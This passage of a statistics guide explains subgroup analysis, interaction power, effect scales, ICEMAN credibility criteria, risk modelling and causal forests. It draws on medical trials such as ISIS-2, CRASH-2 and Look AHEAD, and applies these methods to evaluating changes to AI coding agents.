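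The first large trial of aspirin after transient ischaemic attacks ("mini-strokes") reported that aspirin prevented strokes in men but not in women. According to the ICEMAN manual, many doctors withheld aspirin from women for years because of this result, which later studies failed to replicate.

### How many runs an interaction needs

Interaction tests have a serious weakness of their own, which is that they need far more data than tests of an average effect. Suppose a team makes N runs, half of them with a treatment, and the outcome has variance σ² among both the treated and the untreated runs. The estimated effect is the difference between two averages, each from N/2 runs, so its variance is

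σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N

Now suppose the team splits the runs into two equal subgroups. Each has only N/2 runs, so the variance of the effect within each subgroup is 8σ²/N. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, and its variance is the sum of theirs:

8σ²/N + 8σ²/N = 16σ²/N

The variance of the estimated interaction is four times that of the average effect, so its standard error is twice as large. If the interaction is as large as the average effect, the team needs four times as many runs to detect it with the same power. If it is half as large, the standard error must also be halved, which takes four times as many runs again, or 16 times as many in total.

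A team needs about 1,440 runs to have 80% power to detect a drop in the failure rate from 10% to 6%. If the drop is 6 points in one half of the projects and 2 in the other, the interaction (the difference between the two drops) is 4 points, as large as the average effect, but the team needs about 5,800 runs to detect it with the same power. If the drops are 5 and 3 points, it needs about 23,000. With 1,440 runs, the team would have 29% power to detect the 4-point interaction and 11% power to detect the 2-point one.

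Unequal subgroups make this worse. If a subgroup contains a share f of the runs, the factor of 4 becomes 1/(f(1 − f)). For a programming language with 10% of the runs, the factor is about 11.

Low power also exaggerates the differences that do reach significance. In the case with 11% power, the true interaction is 0.7 standard errors. A significant estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is 2.8 times the true value. A multilevel model partly corrects this by shrinking the subgroup estimates toward the overall effect.

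### The same effect on different scales

Even with unlimited data, whether an effect varies can depend on how the team measures it. For example, here are the two earlier cases of an odds ratio of 2, measured on three scales:

| Failure rate without treatment | With treatment | Odds ratio | Ratio of the two rates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2 | 2 | 1 point |
| 33% | 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 17 points |

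The effect is the same in both groups on the odds scale, but in percentage points it is 17 times as large in the group with more failures. Measured as a ratio of the rates, it is larger in the group with fewer failures.

If the groups start from different rates and the treatment has any effect, that effect cannot be equal on all of these scales. An interaction test therefore applies only to the scale the researchers chose. A standard logistic regression tests for differences in the odds ratio and would find none here. The ICEMAN manual gives the medical example of a diet and exercise programme that reduced the risk of diabetes by a similar proportion in everyone but prevented far more cases among people at high risk.

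The difference in percentage points usually matters most for decisions, because it gives the number of failures that a change would cause or prevent. Odds ratios and ratios of rates are often more stable across groups, which makes them useful for predicting the effect in a new group. Reporting both kinds of measure is sensible.

### How published claims have fared

A 2017 survey covered 64 randomised trials whose abstracts claimed subgroup differences. The trials made 117 such claims, but significant interaction tests supported only 46 (39%). Trial researchers had planned the analyses behind 13 of those 46 in advance, and had corrected only one of the 46 for multiple testing. Later trials or meta-analyses retested five of the 46, and none found a significant difference.

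Five attempts are too few to estimate how many subgroup claims are false, and some of the attempts may have had too little power. But the differences were always smaller in the meta-analyses than in the original trials, as one would expect if researchers had mostly reported differences that chance had exaggerated.

Cancer trials have similar problems. Sherry, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials*, examined 379 large trials that reported subgroup analyses. The median trial evaluated nine subgroup effects. With nine independent tests at the 5% significance level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is 37%. Only one of the 379 trials corrected for the number of tests, and 17% reported interaction tests.

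Researchers in 55 of these trials claimed that the effect differed between subgroups, and 29 of the 55 had no interaction test. Researchers whose trials missed their main goal tested about two more subgroup effects on average and were more likely to claim a difference without an interaction test. A team whose new agent fails to beat the old one overall may be similarly tempted to look for a subgroup where the new agent does better.

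### Differences that held up

Some subgroup differences are real, including one from ISIS-2. The ISIS-2 group specified in the trial's protocol that the most important subgroup analysis would be whether streptokinase worked better when patients received it sooner. The drug reduced the odds of death by 35% in patients who entered the trial within four hours of the start of their pain, and by 17% in those who entered later. When the group pooled six trials, the reductions were 31% within three hours and 14% after more than six hours, a difference of 17 percentage points with a standard error of 7.

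That difference was 2.4 times its standard error and the one for star signs was 2.7 times, so a reader who looked only at the p-values would trust the star-sign finding slightly more. The timing finding is more credible because the researchers planned the analysis, animal studies had already suggested that early treatment mattered, and the result came from several trials. The subgroups also differed only in how much they benefited. Doctors who stopped giving streptokinase after six hours because the effect was weaker would have withheld a drug that probably still saved lives.

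The neck surgery trial also produced a credible difference. Surgery had a lasting benefit for patients whose arteries were at least 70% blocked, but little or none for those with less severe blockages. The protocol had specified this one characteristic and the 70% cut point in advance.

Sometimes a treatment helps one group and harms another, so applying the average effect to everyone can be a mistake. The CRASH-2 trial tested tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, in injured patients. When given within an hour of the injury, the drug lowered the risk of bleeding to death by 32%. Between one and three hours, it lowered the risk by 21%, but after three hours the risk was 44% higher with the drug. The interaction test gave a p-value below 0.0001, and the pattern persisted when the researchers treated time as a continuous variable and when they adjusted for three other characteristics.

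### Five questions about a subgroup claim

The ICEMAN manual is part of an attempt to make such judgments more systematic. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, describe how they reviewed 150 publications, agreed on criteria with a panel of experts and tested drafts on 17 users. For a single trial, ICEMAN has five main questions:

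| Question | Answer that lowers credibility most | Answer that raises it most |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers predict the direction of the difference? | They thought of it afterwards or predicted the opposite | A protocol from before the trial states the direction |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | Earlier evidence points the other way | A related trial found the same difference |
| What is the p-value of the interaction test? | Above 0.05 | 0.005 or less |
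| How many characteristics did they test? | More than ten, with no correction | Three or fewer in a protocol, or a correction for the number |
| How did they divide a continuous characteristic, such as age? | They searched for the best cut point | They used the full range without cut points |

The user then rates the claim's credibility on a scale from very low to high. A single answer in the worst category usually limits the rating to moderate, and two limit it to low. The manual recommends using the overall effect for every subgroup if credibility is low or very low. Using these criteria, Sherry and colleagues rated 94 of the 101 claims in cancer trials as low or very low and none as high. The manual rates even the tranexamic acid finding as only moderate, noting that no earlier trial or cohort study had shown a similar pattern.

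ICEMAN also requires that the characteristic be measured at or before randomisation. An intensive care trial compared strict and conventional control of blood sugar. Strict control seemed to increase deaths among patients who stayed less than three days and reduce them among those who stayed longer. But strict control also shortened stays, so it changed which patients were in each group, which probably produced the apparent difference.

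Agent evaluations can easily make the same mistake by dividing runs into short and long ones. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, a quarter are medium and a quarter are hard, with failure rates of 2%, 10% and 26%. The old model takes few steps on easy tasks and many on the others. The new model has the same failure rate on each kind of task but finishes the medium ones in few steps. The failure rate then rises from 2% to 4.7% among short runs and from 18% to 26% among long runs. The new model looks worse in both groups, although its failure rate has not changed on any kind of task.

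ICEMAN's main limitation is that nobody knows how accurate its ratings are. Its four levels are supposed to correspond roughly to the probability that a difference is real: less than 25%, 25% to 50%, 50% to 75% and more than 75%. To check this, researchers would have to replicate many subgroup findings, which they rarely do. The p-value thresholds are also a compromise among experts who disagreed. ICEMAN is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a source of exact probabilities.

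### Modelling risk or modelling effects

Analysing one characteristic at a time can also give conflicting answers, because every patient belongs to many subgroups. On average, a treatment might help women but harm people over 70, which leaves it unclear whether it would help a 75-year-old woman. *The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement* (Kent, Paulus and colleagues, 2020) recommends models that combine several characteristics, and distinguishes two ways to build them.

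Risk modelling begins with a prediction of how likely the outcome is, ignoring the treatment. For an agent, a model might predict the log-odds of failure, R(x), from features x such as the programming language and the size of the codebase. The team then estimates how the effect depends on this one score:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + bR(x) + cT + dT·R(x)

Here p is the probability of failure, and T is 1 with the treatment and 0 without it. The coefficient d measures whether the odds ratio changes with risk. Effect modelling instead gives each feature its own interaction with the treatment:

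ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ + cT + d₁T·x₁ + … + dₖT·xₖ

Effect modelling with 20 features estimates 20 interaction coefficients instead of one, so it has the same problems of low power and multiple testing as ordinary subgroup analysis.

Risk modelling can be informative even when d is zero. Suppose an instruction halves the odds of failure on every task:

| Predicted failure rate | With the instruction | Failures prevented per 1,000 runs |
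|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 4% | 2.0% | 20 |
| 10% | 5.3% | 47 |
| 30% | 17.6% | 124 |

An instruction that makes the agent stop and ask for confirmation may be worth the delay for the riskiest tasks but not for the safest. Kent and colleagues recommend fitting the risk model to data from other studies or, if that isn't possible, to the treated and untreated cases together. A model fitted only to the untreated cases also fits their chance variation, which can create a false link between risk and the treatment's effect.

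Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, reviewed 65 reports that cited the PATH Statement and used models to predict how treatment effects vary between patients. They judged 87% of the claims from risk models credible, compared with 32% of those from effect models, using criteria adapted from ICEMAN. Part of this gap comes from the criteria, because a risk model tests a single score and so automatically does well on the question about the number of tests. Effect models were rated more credible when their predictions also held in a separate group of patients. Of the 23 claims from risk models, 13 concerned differences in percentage points only, with no difference on the relative scale.

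These differences can matter for treatment. *Potential clinical impact of predictive modeling of heterogeneous treatment effects* (2025), an earlier version of the review, covers 19 reports in which the treatment worked on average but the models identified patients who would get no benefit or suffer net harm. Those patients made up 5% to 67% of the total, depending on the report.

Risk modelling can detect a difference in an effect only if the effect varies with the overall risk of failure. This limitation may matter more for agents than for patients. Suppose a new instruction conflicts with the rules in a few repositories' instruction files. If tasks in those repositories were no riskier than average before the change, the risk model would group them with ordinary tasks, which would hide the problem. A team that suspects such a conflict should test for it directly.

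### Slicing an agent evaluation

Suppose a team compares an old and a new prompt for a coding agent in 6,000 runs, assigning the prompts at random. It then calculates the effect separately for six programming languages, 30 repositories and four types of user. Even if the effect is the same everywhere, interaction tests on these 40 slices will produce about two false positives on average. Go stands out because failures increased:

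| | Old prompt | New prompt | Effect (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 300 of 3,000 (10.0%) | 240 of 3,000 (8.0%) | −2.0 | 0.7 |
| Go | 27 of 300 (9.0%) | 36 of 300 (12.0%) | +3.0 | 2.5 |
| Other languages | 273 of 2,700 (10.1%) | 204 of 2,700 (7.6%) | −2.6 | 0.8 |

The effect in Go differs from the effect in the other languages by 5.6 points, with a standard error of √(2.5² + 0.8²) = 2.6. The uncorrected p-value is 0.03. A Bonferroni correction for the six languages raises it to 0.20, and a correction for all 40 slices would raise it much further. If the team had not predicted a problem in Go and had no earlier evidence of one, the claim that Go differs would rate poorly on most of the ICEMAN questions. The best estimate for Go would then be close to the overall improvement of 2 points.

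If all 600 Go runs come from three repositories, the team has only three examples of how Go projects respond to the new prompt. One repository with an unusual build system could account for the whole result, which would appear as a difference between languages and also as one between repositories. Similarly, if most of the beginners work in one codebase, an apparent difference between user types could come from that codebase.

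A team testing an agent can check a suspicious result much more cheaply than a medical researcher can. About 1,100 new Go runs, split between the two prompts, would give the team 80% power to detect a gap of 5.6 points between Go and the other languages. The test should exclude the original Go runs, since they are the reason for suspecting Go. The original gap is probably exaggerated, so more than 1,100 runs would be better. Meanwhile, if the possible failures are serious, the team can keep the old prompt for Go without strong evidence that the difference is real, because this precaution has little downside.

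Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, handled a similar result with suitable caution. They compared 74 Java repositories that had adopted AI coding agents with 77 similar ones that had not, using the difference-in-differences method. The main outcome was the density of "architectural smells", meaning structural flaws such as circular dependencies, per 1,000 lines of code. It fell by 6.7% relative to the comparison group. The effect seemed to depend on the tool:

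| Tool | Repositories | Change in density | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 44 | −5.1% | 0.039 |
| Copilot | 14 | −4.0% | 0.005 |
| Cursor | 15 | −13.5% | below 0.001 |

Larsen and Moghaddam call the larger effect for Cursor "a hypothesis for replication, not a finding". They had not planned to split the repositories by tool, and they found no sign of a dose-response pattern.

The p-values in the table test whether each effect differs from zero, not whether the tools differ from one another. If the estimates are independent, the gap between Cursor and Copilot is at least 2.2 times its standard error, so a direct test might well have been significant. The caution would still be justified, because each of these two estimates depends on about 15 repositories and the projects chose their own tools. Cursor's users may have differed from Copilot's in ways that also affected their code.

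The result also depends on the choice of outcome. Smell density fell after adoption because the amount of code grew by 12.8% while the total number of smells hardly changed (+1.1%). The larger drop for Cursor may therefore only mean that its users added more code. Agent evaluations that report failures per step or per line can mislead in the same way if a new model takes more steps or writes more lines.

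Larsen and Moghaddam also tested four types of smell separately and applied Holm's correction. The fall in the density of circular dependencies had a p-value of 0.023, the second smallest of the four, so the correction multiplied it by three, and the fall was no longer significant. Only the fall in overly connected "hub" components remained significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.003.

A team can make its results easier to trust by committing a short plan to its repository before the evaluation starts. The plan might list three slices, the expected direction of each difference, the scale for measuring it and the statistical test. For example, the team could predict that a new model will reduce failures by more percentage points in larger codebases, with size treated as a continuous variable. The team can still explore other slices, by hand or with a data-driven search, as long as it uses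 new runs to test anything it finds.

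## How causal forests look for differences in effect

A causal forest searches for differences in a treatment's effect across many characteristics at once. It starts from the results of an experiment and recorded characteristics, such as each task's programming language and codebase size. It uses these to estimate the CATE, the average effect among cases with the same characteristics. It can also find combinations that nobody thought to test, such as an instruction that helps only in large Go projects.

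*Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (Wager and Athey, 2015) introduced causal forests to address a problem with strict rules on subgroup analysis. Researchers who may test only the subgroups they list in advance report fewer false findings, but they can miss strong differences that nobody expected.

### Why predicting failures is not enough

A team can train an ordinary machine-learning model on past runs to predict which tasks an agent will fail, then check the predictions on runs it set aside. It can't train or check a model of effects this way, because the data don't contain Y(1) − Y(0) for any run. Wager and Athey conclude that statistical theory has to play a larger part in estimating effects than in ordinary prediction.

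A model that predicts failures well may also rely on the wrong characteristics. Suppose an agent fails hard tasks far more often than easy ones, but a new instruction lowers both failure rates by 7 percentage points. Suppose also that the instruction helps much more in codebases with automated tests, although the overall failure rate is about the same with and without tests. A predictive model would divide the tasks mainly by difficulty and make little use of whether a codebase has tests, because that barely helps predict failures. To find the difference in effect, an algorithm has to search for it directly.

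### Choosing a split

A causal forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree divides the cases into two groups with a yes-or-no question, then keeps dividing the groups in the same way until they are small. The final groups are called leaves. The estimated effect in a leaf is the average outcome of its treated cases minus the average outcome of its untreated cases, so every leaf needs both.

The tree picks the question that makes the estimated effects on the two sides differ most. It scores each possible split as

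(n_L × n_R / n²) × (τ_L − τ_R)²

Here n is the number of cases in the group, n_L and n_R are the numbers on the left and right of the split, and τ_L and τ_R are the estimated effects on each side.

Suppose a team runs an agent once on each of 400 tasks. Half of the runs, chosen at random, include a new instruction to check the work before finishing. The failure rate is 24% without the instruction and 17% with it, an average cut of 7 points. Two possible splits each put 200 tasks on either side:

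| Question | Cut in failures (percentage points) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Does the codebase have automated tests? | 12 with tests, 2 without | 0.25 × 10² = 25 |
| Is the codebase in Python? | 8 in Python, 6 in other languages | 0.25 × 2² = 1 |

The tree would split on automated tests. A split's score is the variance of the estimated effects. Here the effects are reductions of 12 and 2 points, which are each 5 points from the average of 7, so the score is 5² = 25.

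Recalculating the effects for every possible split takes a lot of computing time, so *Generalized Random Forests* (Athey, Tibshirani and Wager, 2016) uses an approximation. Each case gets a number that indicates whether its result suggests a larger or smaller effect than the group's average. Standard decision-tree software can then look for the split that best separates high numbers from low ones, in a single pass through the data for each characteristic.

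The score of 25 could easily be due to chance. With 400 tasks, the standard error of the gap between the two effects is about 8 points, so a characteristic that makes no difference would score 0.25 × 8² = 16 on average. If the team had recorded 20 independent characteristics that make no difference, the largest gap among them would typically be about 17 points, with a score of about 72. The tree would split on that characteristic even though the instruction worked equally well everywhere.

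### Separate data for splitting and estimating

If the team used the same runs to choose the split and estimate the effects, it would report that false gap of 17 points. Wager and Athey prevent this with a rule they call honesty. Each tree may use a case's outcome to choose the splits or to estimate the effects in the leaves, but not both.

To build an honest tree, the algorithm usually draws a random subsample of the cases and divides it into halves. It chooses the splits with the outcomes in one half and estimates the effects with the outcomes in the other. If a characteristic looked important only by chance, the gap in estimated effects in the second half will be zero on average. An honest tree may still split on a useless characteristic, but the split no longer creates an exaggerated difference.

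Each tree uses half of its subsample to choose splits and the other half to estimate effects. The algorithm draws new halves for every tree, so over the whole forest each case contributes to both steps. Wager and Athey found that these "honest" trees could even be more accurate than standard ones.

Honesty alone doesn't make the estimates correct. Wager and Athey prove that they approach the true CATE as the data grow, with errors that follow a normal distribution, but the proof needs several other assumptions:

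- The cases are independent of one another.
- Among cases with the same characteristics, treatment is as good as random (unconfoundedness).
- Every kind of case has some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it (overlap).
- Average outcomes change gradually as the characteristics change.
- Each tree uses a suitably small share of the data, and every characteristic regularly gets a chance to define a split.

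If a team assigns an instruction at random, unconfoundedness and overlap hold by design, but random assignment does not make the tasks independent if many of them come from the same codebase.

### From trees to neighbours

A single tree is unstable because a slightly different subsample can change its first question and therefore its groups. A forest contains hundreds or thousands of trees, each grown from its own subsample. Wager and Athey average the trees' estimates, while Athey and colleagues use the trees to decide which past cases resemble a new one.

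For each tree, a past task gets a weight of zero if it is in a different leaf from the new task, and 1 divided by the number of cases in the leaf if it is in the same one. The forest then averages these weights over all trees. For example, suppose a forest has three trees, and a past task shares a leaf of 4 tasks with the new one in the first tree, a leaf of 10 in the second and none in the third. Its weight is

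(1/4 + 1/10 + 0) / 3 = 0.12

The weights of all past tasks add up to 1, and the forest estimates the effect mainly from those with the largest weights.

Older methods also look for similar cases, but they measure similarity with a fixed formula that gives irrelevant characteristics as much weight as relevant ones. A causal forest learns which characteristics matter for the effect. If the instruction's effect depends on whether a task has automated tests but not on its language, the forest will group a Python task that has tests with tasks in other languages that also have them. In Wager and Athey's simulations, causal forests were more accurate than nearest-neighbour matching, and their advantage grew with the number of characteristics.

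### Adjusting for difficulty and treatment probability

Neighbours can still differ in how hard they are and in how likely they were to get the treatment. Athey and colleagues correct for this with two preliminary predictions. One is m(x), the expected outcome for a case with characteristics x, ignoring the treatment. The other is e(x), the probability that such a case receives the treatment. The estimated effect is then

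τ(x) = Σ αᵢ(Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ))(Tᵢ − e(Xᵢ)) / Σ αᵢ(Tᵢ − e(Xᵢ))²

where αᵢ is the weight of past case i, Yᵢ is its outcome, and Tᵢ is 1 if it received the treatment and 0 if it did not. The predictions for each case come from models that did not use that case.

The formula measures whether unexpected outcomes tend to occur with unexpected treatment. If an agent fails a task that it had a 90% chance of failing, Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ) is only 0.1, so the failure is weak evidence about the instruction's effect. If it fails a task that it had a 5% chance of failing, the difference is 0.95.

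In simulations where the treatment had no effect but went more often to some kinds of cases than others, the adjustment reduced the mean squared error by 75% to 88%. It made almost no difference when treatment was assigned at random. A team that assigned an instruction by coin toss can set e(x) to 0.5, and predicting the outcome then mainly reduces noise.

To calculate a confidence interval, the software grows the trees in small batches, with all trees in a batch using the same random half of the data. If the batches give very different answers after subtracting the ordinary variation between trees, the estimate depends heavily on which cases happened to be in the data, and the interval is wide. The theory guarantees these intervals only for large samples. Each interval also applies to only one kind of case, so a team that searches hundreds of intervals for an effect that looks harmful still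 has a multiple-testing problem.

### Checking the estimates

A forest's estimates nearly always vary from case to case, whether or not the true effects do. *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* (Athey and Wager, 2019) demonstrates several checks using simulated data for 10,391 pupils in 76 schools. The data were based on a study of US high schools and simulated to protect the pupils' privacy. The study tested a short intervention meant to persuade pupils that they can develop their intelligence, and the intervention raised achievement by about 0.25 on the study's scale.

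The simplest check is to divide the pupils at the median of the forest's estimates and compare the actual effect in the two halves. The effect was 0.053 larger in the half with the higher estimates, but the margin of error was 0.071, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The calibration test checks whether the estimated differences are the right size. It fits a regression to each case's unexpected outcome:

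Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ) = a × τ̄ × (Tᵢ − e(Xᵢ)) + b × (τ(Xᵢ) − τ̄) × (Tᵢ − e(Xᵢ)) + error

Here τ̄ is the average of the forest's estimates. If a is 1, the forest has the average effect right. If b is 1, the estimated differences between cases are also right, and if b is 0, they don't predict the real differences at all. Suppose the forest estimates cuts of 12 and 2 points around an average of 7, a is 1 and b is 0.5. The real differences are then probably about half as large as estimated, which would make the cuts 9.5 and 4.5 points.

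In the school data, a was 1.01, so the average was accurate. But b was 0.32 with a standard error of 0.31, which is weak evidence of real differences. Athey and Wager caution that the test's p-value had not yet been proved valid.

A rank-weighted average treatment effect checks the order of the estimates instead of their size. The team ranks the cases from the largest predicted benefit to the smallest. For each share of the ranking, such as the top 10% or the top half, it calculates how much the actual benefit exceeds the overall average, and then it averages these advantages over all shares. If the forest correctly ranks every task with a cut of 12 points above every task with a cut of 2, the advantage looks like this:

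| Share of tasks, from the top of the ranking | Average cut | Advantage over the overall cut of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.0 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 12.0 | 5.0 |
| 75% | 8.7 | 1.7 |
| 100% | 7.0 | 0 |

The average advantage over all shares is about 3.5 points, compared with close to zero for a random ranking. A positive result means the forest can help a team decide where to use an instruction first, even if it exaggerates the differences.

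These checks are only reliable on cases the forest did not learn from. A forest can automatically predict the effect for each case using only the trees whose subsamples left that case out. But a team that tries several forests and keeps the best one also needs data it set aside from the start. No single held-out case shows its own effect, so the team can instead compare treated and untreated cases within each group the forest identified.

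### Pupils in schools, tasks in codebases

The school study also shows that a causal forest can give badly misleading results when cases come in groups. Pupils in one school share teachers and a local culture, so the intervention may work unusually well there for reasons nobody recorded. A forest that treats the pupils as independent can wrongly attribute the larger effect to recorded characteristics the pupils share.

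Athey and Wager avoided this by drawing whole schools for each tree and then pupils within those schools. To estimate the effect for a pupil, they used only trees whose samples included nobody from that pupil's school. This tests whether the forest can predict effects in a school that was not in its training data.

When Athey and Wager ignored how pupils were grouped into schools, the results looked far stronger. The confidence interval for the average effect was about half as long, the variance of the forest's estimates was 5.8 times as large, and the calibration test showed clear evidence of differences in effect. In one school, the estimates for individual pupils ran from 0.26 to 0.36, although the more careful analysis put the school's average near 0.2. Athey and Wager then trained the same kind of forest on four fifths of the schools and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this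 until they had tested every school. The evidence for differences disappeared, as the test statistic was 0.06 and about 2 would be significant.

Codebases pose the same problem for agents, so a team should sample and hold out whole codebases. If the team also assigns the treatment to whole codebases, for example because an instruction file applies to every task in a project, the experiment is a cluster-randomised trial. *Leveraging machine learning to estimate individualized treatment effects in cluster-randomized trials* (2026) discusses causal forests for this design.

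A simpler test of a hypothesis chosen in advance did find a difference between schools. The effect was smaller in schools where pupils believed more strongly that intelligence is fixed (p = 0.003), though the evidence was weaker after adjusting for other school characteristics (p = 0.10). The forest had used this belief more than any other characteristic, but its general test covered all the characteristics at once and so had less power. A forest is therefore a poor substitute for testing a specific hypothesis directly.

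### Other ways to get a false answer

Confounding can also create false differences. Ihlo and Behr (2026), in *Splitting the Difference*, give an example with six cases and a treatment that does nothing:

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outcome | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Characteristic A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
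| Characteristic B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Characteristic A determines the outcome, and cases with A = 1 are more likely to get the treatment. Splitting by A would give the correct effect of zero on both sides, but that split scores zero because the two effects are equal. Splitting by B gives an effect of 0.5 in the first four cases and zero in the last two. Wager and Athey's original criterion would therefore lead to a split by B, which shows a difference in effect even though the treatment has no effect.

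If the forest could predict the outcome accurately from A, the adjustment for predicted outcomes would remove this error. Ihlo and Behr instead add a second splitting criterion to identify splits that remove bias, so readers of the tree can distinguish them from splits that reflect real differences in effect. Both approaches require a record of A, but random assignment helps even without one.

Missing overlap is common in logs of AI systems. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) discusses routers, which send each request to one of several language models. If a router tends to send harder requests to a larger model, a forest can adjust for this as long as some hard requests also go to the smaller model. If none do, the data contain no comparison for hard requests, and any estimate for them is extrapolated from easier ones.

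When failures are rare, a causal forest has too few of them to estimate how an effect differs between kinds of task. Suppose an instruction lowers the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, and a team makes 5,000 runs with it and 5,000 without. The team should expect 25 failures with the instruction and 50 without, which is enough to detect the average effect. But if the estimate for one kind of task depends on 200 similar runs, half of them with the instruction, the expected numbers are 0.5 and 1. There is about a 22% chance that those 200 runs contain no failures at all. The standard error would be about 1.2 percentage points, more than twice the effect. Adding trees would not help, because they would use the same few failures.

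As in an ordinary subgroup analysis, the team must also leave out anything measured after the treatment began. If the treatment is a new instruction to run a project's tests, splitting on whether the project already had working tests would be safe, but splitting on whether the agent ran them would be misleading.

### Look AHEAD

Medical researchers have used causal forests to reanalyse several large trials. One of these, the Look AHEAD trial, assigned 5,145 adults with type 2 diabetes and excess weight to an intensive programme of diet and exercise or to occasional education sessions. After a median of 9.6 years, the rate of cardiovascular events in the programme group was 0.95 times that in the education group (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.09), so the trial did not show a cardiovascular benefit.

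In 2017, Baum, Scarpa and colleagues reanalysed the trial with a causal forest. According to Mount Sinai (2017), where they worked, the programme helped most patients but led to much worse outcomes in a small subgroup. Medical Xpress' *Machine-learning techniques unlock benefit of weight loss for type 2 diabetes patients* (2017) describes the larger group as the 85% of participants whose diabetes was moderately or poorly controlled, or who rated their own health as good. The other 15% had well-controlled diabetes but rated their health as poor. Baum and colleagues concluded that harm in this group had hidden the benefit to everyone else.

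A causal forest is most useful when harm to some patients cancels a benefit to others in the average. But for harm to 15% of patients to cancel a benefit to the other 85%, the harm per patient must be almost six times as large as the benefit, and a difference that extreme needs confirmation.

A later analysis of the same trial makes the finding harder to trust. *Association of Lifestyle Intervention With Risk for Cardiovascular Events* (Bancks, Pilla and colleagues, 2023) used an ordinary regression to test whether the effect depended on HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. The programme reduced the rate of cardiovascular events by 32% in the fifth of patients with the lowest HbA1c and increased it by 27% in the fifth with the highest.

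Patients with very high HbA1c have poorly controlled diabetes, so the forest placed them in the group that benefited. Both findings can be true, since a group may benefit on average while some of its members do not. But a doctor who followed the forest's rule would recommend the programme to patients for whom Bancks and colleagues estimate harm. Both searches for differences took place after the trial ended, so neither is conclusive.

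Part of the apparent harm may also come from better detection. Among patients with the highest HbA1c, those in the programme had more hospital stays for chest pain but fewer deaths. Bancks and colleagues suggest that doctors may have watched them more closely and found milder problems earlier.

### Do the findings carry over?

Raghavan, Josey and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effects based on causal forests*, tested whether a forest's findings in one trial held in another. Both trials compared intensive with standard control of blood sugar in type 2 diabetes. ACCORD had 10,251 patients and VADT had 1,791. An earlier causal forest had divided the ACCORD patients into four subgroups, using age, body mass index (BMI) and the haemoglobin glycation index (HGI), which measures how far HbA1c exceeds the level that fasting blood sugar predicts. The table gives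 the change in the risk of death with intensive control, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Subgroup | ACCORD | VADT |
|---|---|---|
| Low HGI, BMI below 30, under 61 | −2.3 (−4.5 to −0.2) | +2.2 (−6.0 to 10.4) |
| Low HGI, BMI below 30, 61 or older | +0.7 (−1.6 to 3.1) | +3.4 (−7.3 to 14.2) |
| Low HGI, BMI 30 or above | +0.9 (−0.4 to 2.1) | +2.4 (−2.9 to 7.7) |
| High HGI | +3.7 (1.5 to 6.0) | −0.8 (−4.8 to 3.1) |

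In ACCORD, the effect was 6.0 points worse in the last subgroup than in the first, whereas in VADT it was 3.0 points better. The pattern did not replicate, but VADT was too small for a strong test, with only 140 patients in the first subgroup. The two gaps differ by about 1.8 times the standard error, so chance could explain the disagreement.

The trials also differed in ways that could have changed the result. Women made up 38% of the ACCORD patients but 3% of those in VADT, and the trials had different blood sugar targets. When Raghavan and colleagues reweighted the VADT patients to resemble those in ACCORD, the last subgroup again did worse than the first, but all four confidence intervals included zero.

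Raghavan and colleagues also fitted a new forest to each trial and compared how much each forest relied on each characteristic. The two rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.75, but HGI ranked first in ACCORD and ninth in VADT, and BMI ranked fourth in ACCORD and fifteenth in VADT. The rankings are based on how often a forest splits on a characteristic, with more weight for early splits. They do not show the direction of the effect, so two forests can rely on the same characteristics and still lead to opposite treatment recommendations.

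A forest fitted to both trials together produced seven subgroups. Effects ranged from −3.9 to +4.7 points across the subgroups, and each subgroup's effect was similar in the two trials. This similarity is encouraging, but the forest used both trials to define the subgroups, so an independent test would require a third trial.

Brantner, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Mental Health*, combined four trials of two antidepressants to predict treatment effects for patients in new settings. They estimated effects within each trial, using causal forests among other methods, then measured how much the estimates for the same kind of patient differed between trials. The resulting interval for a patient in a new health system accounts for both this variation and the uncertainty within each trial. They found no strong evidence that which drug worked better depended on patient characteristics,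 except possibly age. A team could treat its codebases as the trials and calculate the same kind of interval for a codebase it has not tested.

Simpler methods may also do as well as causal forests. In *Comparison of causal forest and regression-based approaches to evaluate treatment effect heterogeneity*, Venkatasubramaniam, Mateen and colleagues (2023) found that standard regression did better than a causal forest for choosing diabetes treatments. They recommend always comparing a forest's results with those of a regression.

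### Using forests on data from AI systems

Frauen and colleagues argue that developers of language models use causal methods less than they could, although many of their decisions concern the effect of a change. With agents, a team can repeat the same task with and without an instruction to estimate the effect on each task directly. It can then fit an ordinary regression forest to show how these estimates depend on the characteristics of the task. Athey and Wager similarly estimated the effect in each school and fitted a regression forest to the 76 results. The results were close to those from the causal forest and gave no clearer evidence of differences in effect.

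In live traffic, each user makes a request once and reacts to one response, so a company can't observe how the same user would have reacted to another version of the agent. If the company assigns two versions to users at random, it can fit a causal forest to the results, with the users' characteristics as inputs and each user's requests grouped together.

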